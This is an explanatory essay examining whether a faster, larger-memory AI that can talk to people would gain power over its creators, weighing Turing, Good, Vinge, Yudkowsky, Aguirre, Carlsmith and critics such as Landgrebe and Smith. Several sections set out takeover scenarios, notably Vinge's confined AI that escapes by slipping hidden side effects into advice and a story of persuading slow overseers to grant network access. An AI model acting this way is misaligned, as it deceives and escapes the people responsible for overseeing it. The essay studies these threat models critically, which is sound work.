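# Would a faster artificial mind with a larger memory, able to talk to people, become more powerful than its creators?

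## What the question asks and where it came from

According to the speed argument, a machine mind that thought faster than people, remembered more and could communicate with them would become more powerful than its creators. The mathematician Alan Turing made an early version of the argument on British radio in about 1951, and people still make it. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, never need sleep, and can copy themselves and trade experiences. Critics have answered that a mind needs a body, that power comes from society and not from single minds, and that machines do not share the human kind of communication.

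Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The machine thinks at least as well as a person.
2. It thinks faster than a person.
3. It remembers more than a person.
4. It has a channel to people, meaning some way of exchanging information with them.
5. Therefore it comes to have more power than its creators.

The premises are about a mind and its connections, but the conclusion is about power, so it follows only if a mind that out-thinks people and can talk to them can use that advantage to control events. This assumption is usually left unstated. A critic can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion by rejecting it.

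The argument is also conditional. It concerns what would follow if a machine met all four premises, so a machine that meets only one or two does not test it. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections, Yampolskiy (2021) repeats a remark that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had collected from AI researchers, that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and didn't take over the world. But a calculator is fast at only one thing and cannot think about anything else, so it fails premise 1, and its harmlessness is not evidence against the argument.

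### "Could gain power" and "would try to"

The speed argument is about what a machine would be able to do, and the four premises don't address whether it would be disposed to do it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* calls properties like fragility, a glass's tendency to break when struck, dispositions, and treats them as related to abilities but distinct from them. A person who is able to swim, for example, may have no inclination to go near water.

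People often confuse whether a machine could gain power with whether it would try. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued that evolution built the drive to control resources and influence others into humans, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. If LeCun is right, a machine might be able to gain power but never try. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), by contrast, describes power seeking as a tendency to keep options open and acquire resources because these help with almost any goal. A machine could do this without wishing to dominate anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that controlling resources might serve a machine's other objectives, but say this does not mean every capable AI must seek power. They also treat capability, autonomy and access as separate conditions, so a very able system with no freedom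 to act and nothing to act through may pose little danger.

An artificial mind may become more powerful than its creators without trying to. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could gradually delegate more decisions to machines until humans no longer have influence, without any attempt to seize power.

### Speed, memory and channels

"Faster" can mean higher serial speed or higher throughput. Serial speed is how fast one chain of thought runs, where each step needs the result of the step before. Throughput is the total amount of thinking done per second, including everything that runs in parallel. A supermarket that goes from one till to ten serves ten times as many customers an hour, but each cashier still scans a basket at the old pace. Similarly, running ten thousand copies of a machine increases the total amount of thinking without speeding up any single chain of thought.

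Subjective time is time measured by how much thinking a mind gets done, not by the clock. A mind with a thousand times a person's serial speed does an eight-hour working day's thinking in 29 seconds. Waits are longer in subjective time by the same ratio, so if a colleague takes ten minutes to answer a message, the machine has the equivalent of a week to think about something else.

Working memory is what a mind can hold and use at one moment, like the digits someone keeps track of while multiplying 47 by 36 in their head. In a language model (an AI system trained to continue text, the kind behind chatbots), it is mainly the context window, the text the model can take into account at once. Long-term memory is what a mind has stored and can bring back later, like the address of a childhood home. Storing information is easier than recalling it when it is needed. In *Speculations Concerning the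 First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good estimated that nobody learns more than ten million statements in a lifetime, which machines of the day could already store. At a hundred characters each, those statements would take up one gigabyte, a small fraction of a modern phone's storage. Good was impressed by people's ability to recall the right statement among the ten million at the right moment.

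A channel is any way the machine and people exchange information, such as text, speech or files. Its bandwidth is the amount of information it carries per second, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A ten-digit telephone number holds about 33 bits, so someone who reads it aloud in five seconds sends roughly 7 bits per second. A good home internet line carries a hundred million bits per second.

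### Power, and more power than whom

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, also distinguishes two senses of power. "Power to", in its broadest use, is the ability to get things done, while "power over" is a relation between two parties. Alice has power over Bob, at a minimum, if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She might do it by making his life go better or worse, by changing the options open to him, or by changing what he believes and wants. A machine that can act only through text can most directly change what people believe and want. A machine that designs excellent drugs for whoever asks has a great deal of "power to" but perhaps very little "power over".

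The phrase "its creators" is vague. It might mean the engineer who wrote the code, the company that paid for it, or humankind with all its tools, and these differ greatly in power.

It seems easy to argue that a machine could surpass a single engineer who built it, at least at narrow tasks. By 1960, checkers programs could learn, within 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, to beat the person who had programmed them.

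A company is harder to surpass because its people think in parallel, and because it owns the machine's building and pays for its electricity. A firm of 5,000 people does 5,000 person-hours of thinking every hour, while a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person does 1,000. The firm might therefore solve any problem that splits cleanly into parts faster than the machine, though the machine would be faster on any problem that is one long chain of steps.

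Becoming more powerful than humankind would be harder still. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) sorts power into five kinds and links each to the institutions that carry it: economic (banks and supply chains), epistemic (research institutions), narrative (media), authoritative (governments and courts) and physical (armies and infrastructure). People already run all of these institutions and have other AI systems to help them. Even a convincing argument for how a machine could defeat one engineer may therefore be no evidence that it could defeat humankind.

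The difficulty doesn't always rise in that order, either. Lazar points out that someone who can shift each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent has almost no power over any one voter, yet may decide a close election. A machine that talks to millions of people could similarly influence a whole country while being unable to make its own engineer do much.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

Turing gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (about 1951) on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. He thought that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. Between those two statements he gave a reason, which was that the machines would not die and would be able to converse with each other to sharpen their wits. Quotations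 often leave this reason out; the timeline of early ideas by Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, has an ellipsis at that point. Conversation was therefore part of the idea from the beginning, but the passage describes it only among machines and does not explain how they would get people to do anything.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, granted in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but warned that this understanding may not come in time. A driver who sees a wall may still hit it before the car stops, and when a machine processes data faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." Wiener's argument does not need premise 1, because machines no more intelligent than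 people can still act too fast for people to correct them.

But Wiener's reasoning does not fully support the speed argument, because his examples show people losing control, and it does not follow that the machine gains power. In one example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner by making bottles that can't be sold, but the factory does not become powerful. Lazar's account suggests that a system that applies rules its makers wrote is probably their tool, whereas one that has learned its own rules, and operates at a speed and scale beyond their effective control, perhaps exercises power itself.

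Wiener came closer to the full conclusion with a comparison to slavery. He argued that masters want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but that the two do not go together. He suggested that clever Greek philosophers must often have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them. This is close to premise 4, with the slave gaining power through daily conversation. But it is a conjecture, and Wiener named no actual case. Even if he was right, the conclusion depends heavily on the comparison chosen, since a slave who dominated his master still had no power over Rome.

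Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, considered speed, memory and communication together. He expected electronic components to run about a million times as fast as a neuron, and machines to link up and act as one, while human committees would be limited to "the slow medium of speech". The machines would offer political and economic advice, and people would heed it if it was sensible and came out of impressive-looking boxes. Good also allowed for a disappointing outcome in which machines have an immense store of information but only a little intelligence. Those machines would still transform research and trading, translate languages and write poetry at great speed, though most of the poetry would be uninspired. Good thought this outcome unlikely, but in allowing for it he conceded that speed and memory are not enough to establish the conclusion if premise 1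 fails.

The 1965 paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and later writers repeat this definition. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good had been considering the idea for years, and Muehlhauser traces it to a 1959 paper. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, on condition that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." People often leave out this condition when they quote the sentence, as organism.earth's page of Good's sayings does. The shortened sentence is a cheerful forecast, but Good made the outcome depend on the machine's disposition, which is the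 "would it try" question again.

Good's argument differs from the speed argument because it relies mainly on improving the quality of thought through design, and less on raw speed. Good thought computers would probably have a millionfold advantage in pulse rate. But the brain does so much in parallel that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" as well, which in the terms used above means that serial speed would not make up for a lack of throughput. Good left some room for doubt, since reliable components might need fewer operations than neurons do. Good also expected the instructor to use language to teach the machine rapidly, and the machine to use it later to teach the instructor.

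Good's dates for the machine were wrong. He guessed 1978 in the earlier essay, and in the later one he thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. Later writers continued to use his reasoning. Vernor Vinge quoted his definition in the 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the name "speed superintelligence" to a mind that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.

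### Where the objections strike

The three objections do not challenge premises 2 or 3. Yampolskiy's survey does list the complaint that speed alone does not increase intelligence, but the speed argument does not depend on speed doing so, because premise 1 supplies the intelligence separately.

The objection that a mind needs a body has two versions. The stronger is that premise 1 is false, because a machine without senses and limbs would never come to think as well as a person. The weaker is that even if a machine could think that well, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because something that can only talk can't do much. Yampolskiy records the weaker version as "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us".

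People who hold that power comes from society can accept all four premises. They dispute the unstated assumption that thinking leads to control, most strongly when the artificial mind is compared with humankind as a whole.

The objection about communication is to premise 4. People who work together form joint goals and attend to things jointly, each knowing that the other does so too. Psychologists call this capacity shared intentionality. If human cooperation depends on it, a machine could exchange any amount of text with people and still lack the kind of communication that the argument assumes.

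## The case that speed, memory and a channel are enough

### A prisoner with slow captors

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave a compact version of the speed argument. He was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who agreed that superhuman machines were coming and that they threatened people, but thought their makers could confine them with rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge argued that physical confinement was impractical. He asked the reader to imagine being a prisoner at home, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

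At that ratio, the prisoner lives through a year in 32 seconds of the masters' time, and can spend ten years on a single answer while they wait about five minutes. Giving the answer as much thought as the prisoner did would take the masters ten years. Checking a plan is often quicker than devising one, so they may not need that long, but they would have to be enormously better at checking than the prisoner is at devising.

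The argument depends on the word "advice". The masters have locked up an adviser, which is useful to them only if they use its advice. Drexler's proposal assumes that people will act on the results, so some of what the prisoner writes will lead to action outside the box. The prisoner needs only a suggestion that helps the masters and has a side effect they miss. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version of the essay, Vinge dropped the advice and wrote only that the prisoner could find a way to escape. The original wording makes the better argument because it includes the means of escape, which is the masters' own wish to use the answers.

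Still, this is an appeal to intuition. Readers find it convincing partly because the prisoner is a human who already knows how people think and obviously wants to get out. Vinge built that knowledge and desire into his example, but a machine might lack either.

Vinge also thought there were limits to what speed can do. He called a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman", and expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a millionfold speed, three weeks would be 57,000 years for the mind. He gave a harsher estimate in a passage about immortality in the revised essay, where he wrote that after a few thousand years, a mind whose capacity never grew would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. At the same speed, three thousand years would pass in about 26 hours of outside time.

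Vinge also asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog, and he plainly thought it would not. Speed multiplies the ability a mind already has, so the speed argument needs its first premise, that the machine thinks at least as well as a person.

### Fast minds and the limits of the brain

Bostrom's speed superintelligence resembles Vinge's prisoner, except that it isn't confined. The simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a program that copies a human brain closely enough to think as that person would. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* on what such a program could do. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual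 work in one working day.

In the same passage, Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup while a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's watches it fall for several hours. That is too long for a one-metre fall, which takes 0.45 seconds, or 75 minutes as the fast mind experiences it. The mind uses the time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. It doesn't catch the cup, and presumably the shop can't deliver the new one any faster than usual.

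A fast mind might also develop other advantages. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, describes two other forms of superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. The three forms are initially good at different tasks, but each could eventually lead to the others, so Bostrom holds that their "indirect reach" is the same. This partly answers Vinge's worry about burn-out. A mind that started out no cleverer than a good engineer could use its extra centuries to design a cleverer one, as Good had suggested in the 1960s. The mind must already be capable of engineering, so speeding up a dog's mind would not be enough.

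The summary also compares one fast mind with a group of people. Someone whose mind ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. The summary suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well, though groups have the advantage of bringing together people who know different things.

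Why expect a machine to be so much faster at all? Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that human thinking, even in groups and with the help of technology, depends on the brain, and that the brain is a very specific and limited organ. Carlsmith lists its constraints:

- cell count (about a hundred billion neurons, which have to fit inside a skull)
- energy (about 20 watts)
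- communication speed (nerve signals travel at some hundreds of metres per second at most, while light covers 300 million)
- signalling frequency (neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor ticks about two billion times)
- memory capacity
- reliability of components
- input and output bandwidth

These limits come from human cells and skulls, and a mind made of other parts need not share them. Carlsmith thinks it very likely that a system free of some or all of them could learn, reason and communicate much better than people can.

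*Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book published by the research project AI Impacts, describes how slow neurons and a small working memory limit human thought. Neurons are so slow that anything the brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence, so the brain has to do much of its work in parallel. If a signal must travel between any two parts of a brain and back within ten milliseconds, the brain can be only about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic system with the same delay could be as big as a dwarf planet. Human working memory holds four or five chunks of information. Bostrom warns against comparing this directly with a computer's memory chips, but he expects machines to hold much more, which might let them grasp at once relationships that people have to work through laboriously.

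None of this shows how fast a machine would think. A processor's clock ticks ten million times faster than a neuron fires, but a thought may take far more ticks than firings, and the ten-thousandfold figure for a whole mind needs separate evidence. Even a machine that thinks fast may not be able to act as fast. *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, an online post, recommends slow-motion footage to convey how people would look to a fast machine. One commenter objects that processing ten million times faster may not make a machine ten million times more capable, since it may have to work through physical processes that run at human timescales. The commenter asks for at least one concrete example of something a machine's speed would let it do to people that other people could not. Vinge's prisoner comes closest to an answer in the early literature, and that example relies on persuasion.

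Carlsmith is also careful about the step from ability to power. Some people argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. In Carlsmith's own argument, people permanently lose power only if several other things are also true, including that people deploy such systems and that some of the systems seek power. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of this catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised it to more than 10 per cent. So one can accept everything on the list of the brain's limits and still think that machines will probably not take over.

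### Half a billion years in three days

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) puts all of humanity in the prisoner's position. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one every second, and each change carries one bit. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when 4,194,304 bits have arrived. A second batch arrives ten years later. Scientists realize that each batch is something like one frame of a film shot in a universe with different physics, and they work out much of that physics within a few frames.

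Over a far longer period, the humans realise that the senders are slow and not very bright, and that our universe is probably a simulation on the senders' computers. They study the senders' psychology, persuade them to grant access to their network, and get one of them to carry out the first physical step of a plan without understanding it. All this takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans.

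The ratio is about sixty billion to one. At that ratio, frames that reach the humans ten years apart leave the senders about five milliseconds apart. By comparison, Bostrom's mind, which runs ten thousand times faster than a human one, would do 82 years of thinking in the same three days. Even the ratio between the speeds of a processor's clock and a neuron is about six thousand times smaller than the story requires.

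Yudkowsky wrote the story to answer the objection that there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from a small amount of data. He agrees that the limit exists, since one more bit of evidence cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. But twenty well-chosen bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million, and a single frame in the story has over four million bits, though many of them are redundant. People learn far less from what they see than this limit allows. The argument is sound whether or not one believes the plot, and it matters for the fourth premise because a narrow channel would not necessarily keep a fast mind ignorant of the people at the other end.

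Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion, that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third video frame of a falling apple. The story can't support this, because its scientists have ten years and most of the planet's brainpower to study each frame, and because Yudkowsky chose a universe that they would be able to work out.

The fast side in the story also has much more than speed. It is a civilisation, with universities, rival research groups and a stock of mathematics to draw on. Its people are cleverer than real people, and one in every thousand is a potential Einstein. They are also impossibly patient. Most of the species lies frozen while a crew of nine geniuses, clones known to work well together, runs the Earth and keeps to the plan. No human institution has pursued one purpose for even a hundred-thousandth of that time. The narrator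 says that the aliens "weren't very smart" even apart from their slowness, so the story cannot show that slowness alone defeated them.

Nine crew members working at a time for half a billion years do 4.5 billion years of work, which the world's present workforce does in less than two years. A slow civilisation of our size could therefore do the same amount of thinking. Speed lets the humans finish it before the aliens have had three days to notice anything.

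Without these extras, the story has one mind of ordinary human ability that thinks ten thousand times as fast as its captors, who are as clever as it is and may well be suspicious. It gets 27 years to think for every day of theirs, which is still a remarkable advantage in preparing what to say. But the humans in the story also have a dim and trusting audience that does as they hope, and this mind does not. A commenter on *That Alien Message The Animation*, an online discussion of a film of the story, agrees that the story is a poor analogy for the risk from AI, but defends it as a semi-reasonable way to see why "very superhuman" machines with the wrong aims would be dangerous. The phrase "very superhuman" implies that more than speed is involved.

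### Advantages that grow with computing power

Vinge and Yudkowsky had to imagine their fast minds, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) could point to existing systems. Their report, *From AGI to ASI*, written mostly by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, lists six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve.

The first advantage is input and output speed. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and with suitable sensors and actuators a machine could also deal with the physical world at increasingly high bandwidth. The second is internal processing speed, since more computing power can raise either serial speed or throughput. Genewein and colleagues expect a major advantage over biology even if each addition of computing power brings less than the one before. They write that a machine's working memory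 can also be far larger than a person's, and faster to read and write. Current systems have already memorised large parts of the internet, and the researchers think the technical limit is probably still far off.

The other three advantages exist because a digital mind is a file. It can move to a better computer, people can copy it exactly, including its memories, and the copies can share what each has learned. A group of copies starts to look like a society, which is relevant to the objection that power comes from society.

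Genewein and colleagues also estimate how quickly the advantages could grow. Each year, computing per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.5, investment rises by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together these multiply effective computing power by a little over 11 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, so for every copy of today's AI running now, there could be more copies than there are people. But most of this growth would allow more work to be done in parallel, while Vinge's prisoner needs a single train of thought to run faster.

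The report defines artificial superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. Such a system would be much more capable than Bostrom's fast human mind. By definition it can out-think a large organisation, so anyone who grants that it exists has already accepted part of what the critics dispute.

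Even so, the authors state that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Physical law and the inherent difficulty of some computations would still limit it, and they do not promise that it could cure ageing or restore the climate. They also say that digital minds have drawbacks, such as that they may use more energy than analogue computation. In a footnote they add that law, regulation and the interfaces through which AI acts on the world will matter greatly, but they leave these out of the forecast. Those are the things that would turn a thinking advantage into power over people, so the report is much better evidence for premises 2 and 3 than for the conclusion.

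### Slow overseers

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that people could not keep control of a superintelligent system. If so, a machine may not need to escape from anyone. Aguirre counts people as having meaningful control only if they can understand the system, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

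Aguirre's central analogy is a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of a rapidly growing company. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, explains that several working weeks go by whenever the executive sleeps. (Eight hours at fifty to one is 400 hours, or ten 40-hour weeks.) Staff who need a decision can't wait that long, so with good intentions they find ways to act without the executive. Decisions gradually move to the people who can make them in time, without any rebellion, and the executive may still keep the title.

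Aguirre's argument needs a speed ratio of only fifty, where Vinge assumed a million and Yudkowsky sixty billion. The lower ratio is enough because the company's staff already run the company, whereas the prisoner has to talk people into acting. Aguirre extends the point to a loyal machine by asking the reader to imagine being a newly made artificial mind devoted to its creator, a potted fern. The fern has perhaps left some detailed notes and can answer one question a week. However devoted the machine is, it will have to make many judgements on its own, which makes it doubtful that the fern is in control.

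People with no stake in this analogy accept part of the reasoning. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the thinking speed of human operators, along with their expertise, attention to detail and reliability, among the natural limits on which systems people could control even in principle. It suggests using AI systems that do not pursue goals of their own to check a fast agent's proposed actions and block them where necessary. The slow executive could similarly install automatic rules that work at the company's pace. Aguirre allows that formally verified systems, developed with extreme care and expanded gradually, might in theory remain under control, but thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of how companies now build AI.

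AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets out a related argument, in which people hand most decisions to superior machines and so lose control of the future. It then gives a counterargument from everyday experience, that people already own software far superior to themselves, some of which makes many decisions for them, and generally don't seem to lose power by owning it. This is a fair point, but most such software is superior at one job, like the calculator, whereas Aguirre's executive is slower than the company at everything.

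### The two steps that carry the weight

All these versions of the argument need thinking time to turn into good plans, and plans to turn into action through other people.

One reason to doubt the first step is that more time doesn't help a mind that lacks the ability, as with Vinge's dog. Another is that a capable mind may run out of questions it can settle by thinking. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a superintelligent system starts with the knowledge of its day, and that new knowledge of the physical world comes only as fast as experiments, so a significant breakthrough takes months to years. Defenders of the speed argument can reply, as Yudkowsky does, that people have worked out only a small part of what follows from the data they already have. How much is left to work out must differ a lot between,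 say, mathematics and medicine.

Some who hold this view think a text channel is enough for the second step. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of positions, records the claim that a machine which thinks "both faster and better than a human" could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. "Better" goes beyond the speed argument's first premise. The governance paper disputes the step even for a machine that does persuade somebody, because a decisive transfer of control must still pass institutional and technical chokepoints such as mandatory authorisation. In its simulations, the delays at these chokepoints remove a disproportionate share of the most intelligent agents' advantage, because those agents waste little time searching and so little of the waiting overlaps with search.

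In Vinge's example the masters follow the faster mind's advice, and in Yudkowsky's the aliens suspect nothing, so both assume that the faster mind can get others to act. The company in Aguirre's example doesn't have to persuade anyone to act, but only because the executive has already handed it the work.

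## The objection that a mind needs a body

The claim that a mind needs a body has a strong version and a weak one. The strong version, that nothing without a living body could ever think as well as a person, contradicts the speed argument's first premise. The weak version is that a mind without a body would lack certain kinds of knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle or calm a frightened child. A machine could lack that knowledge and still be better than people at planning or science, so the weak version limits the first premise without refuting it.

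### Why a computer could not model a brain

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, have worked out the strong claim in most detail. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that a machine as intelligent as a person is impossible for mathematical reasons. They are strict materialists, so they do not appeal to a soul. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

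1. Human intelligence is the work of a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings.
2. Nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts a complex system well enough to reproduce its behaviour.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to model the human system that has it.
5. Therefore no computer will ever have it.

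A complex system, in the technical sense used here, takes in energy, changes its own parts and behaves differently in different contexts. A car is complicated but not complex. Its parts and the ways they interact stay the same, so engineers can write equations for it. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, counts every organism, every family and the New York Stock Exchange as complex. The Chernobyl power station was not complex in normal operation, but became complex when its operators caused the power surge of April 1986.

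The argument's central mathematical claim is that complex systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give the example of a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together leave a player with 90 per cent of the original stake, so almost everyone slowly goes broke. If each player starts with £100, the average after a hundred rounds is about £13,000, while the typical player has 52 pence.

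Training a machine learning model f means adjusting it until its average error on n examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), is small, where ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(xᵢ) is from the right answer yᵢ. A small average error guarantees good results on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the situations in human life never come from a fixed distribution, so a trained model will keep meeting situations for which its examples did not prepare it. People also meet such situations but respond adequately without preparation, an ability Landgrebe and Smith call intelligence.

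This is a good reason to distrust a model in new situations, but it does not show that the model must fail. Students who have practised only on past exam papers have no guarantee of passing a new one, but many do.

Critics often reply that the brain is a physical system, and that a universal computer could in principle simulate any finite physical system, as the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that applying it to a brain would require the equations and starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They add that even an exact simulation would only reproduce one brain's path and could not predict an open environment. The practical difficulty is real, but the last point weakens their case, because a simulation that reproduced one brain's path would think as well as a person, which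 is all the first premise requires.

### Conversation and the will

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, had already applied this reasoning to conversation. They argue that a generally intelligent machine is impossible because it would have to be able to converse about anything, and no mathematical model can capture human dialogue. They describe speech as a bodily activity in which a speaker watches the listener's face and adjusts both the words and the purpose behind them, much as a hand reaching for an object adjusts when it touches it.

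People also leave much of their meaning unsaid. "After Paris we need to get to Abbeville before nightfall" might come from British tourists on their way to the Somme battlefields, or from Oklahoma truck drivers going from Paris, Texas, to Abbeville, Louisiana. A recording contains the words but not the listener's interpretation, so Landgrebe and Smith think recordings can never supply the training data a machine would need. A pause is even harder to interpret, because the other person may have finished or may be engaged in a battle of wills. To respond properly, a listener needs a lifetime's experience and a goal in responding, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that machines have neither.

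In 2019, proponents of this objection could point to chatbots that gave themselves away at once, but some later ones do not. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants talk to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then judge which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it over the real person 73 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time. Five minutes is short, however, and when Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) set no time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, only one participant mistook the machine for the human. They used an older model, GPT-4, so time alone may not explain the difference.

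Landgrebe and Smith do not accept Turing's test as a criterion. They require a machine to converse on an open-ended range of subjects without the person having to make any special effort because it is a machine. The speed argument does not require a machine to meet this standard, since a machine may influence people who know what it is and have to phrase their questions carefully.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, hold that nobody can model will or consciousness mathematically, so machines will never have either. According to *Where this is no will there is no way*, Thomson's 2023 interview about the book, the will behind ChatGPT belongs to the people who make and use it. If this is right, no machine will ever want power, though one might still accumulate it while pursuing a goal its makers set.

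The speed argument doesn't depend on the machine being conscious either. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes theories, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth's, that tie consciousness to the way a living body regulates itself to survive. If one of these theories is correct, a computer probably feels nothing, but it may still plan well.

### Copying a brain and matching it

The argument against machine intelligence depends heavily on its fourth step, that engineers would have to model the human system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, attacks this step by distinguishing emulation from simulation. A machine that emulates someone's arithmetic follows the same procedure as the person, while one that simulates it only has to get the same answers. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, thinks many AI researchers want only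 simulation.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, because psychiatric illness and intoxication impair it even when only part of the brain goes wrong. This shows that a brain needs its parts, but not that every intelligent thing needs the same ones. Similarly, an aeroplane can fly without the feathers that a bird needs.

The two authors also deny demanding a perfect copy. They say that nobody can model even a foraging parrot well enough to reproduce how it masters a new situation without trial and error. That may be true, but a machine might master the situation in some other way, without modelling the parrot.

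Rapaport also asks in what sense the modelling is impossible. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running, by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof, but argue that no known mathematics will do and conclude that none ever will. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says it would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and he and Landgrebe compare a generally intelligent machine to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport replies that perpetual motion contradicts the laws of physics, whereas building a generally intelligent machine is at most extremely difficult.

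Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, makes a similar point with hurricanes. Nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but scientists can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Likewise, engineers who could not copy any particular person might still produce something new with human-level intelligence. Simon also doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as the argument assumes. Their understanding of the world is rough and often wrong, and arguably their best tool for coping with a hurricane is a computer model.

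So even if nobody can model the brain, something else might still match its abilities. Engineers do not need to understand an ability to produce it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledged in 2019 that training can generate models that people could not have designed and often cannot explain. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) concludes from this that complexity may not prevent people from building an intelligent machine, but may prevent them from ever guaranteeing that it is safe.

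### Proofs without a body

Whether machines can match human abilities is therefore a question of evidence, and the evidence from mathematics changed a great deal in 2026. In May, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test on which the best score had been about 5 per cent fourteen months earlier. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed.

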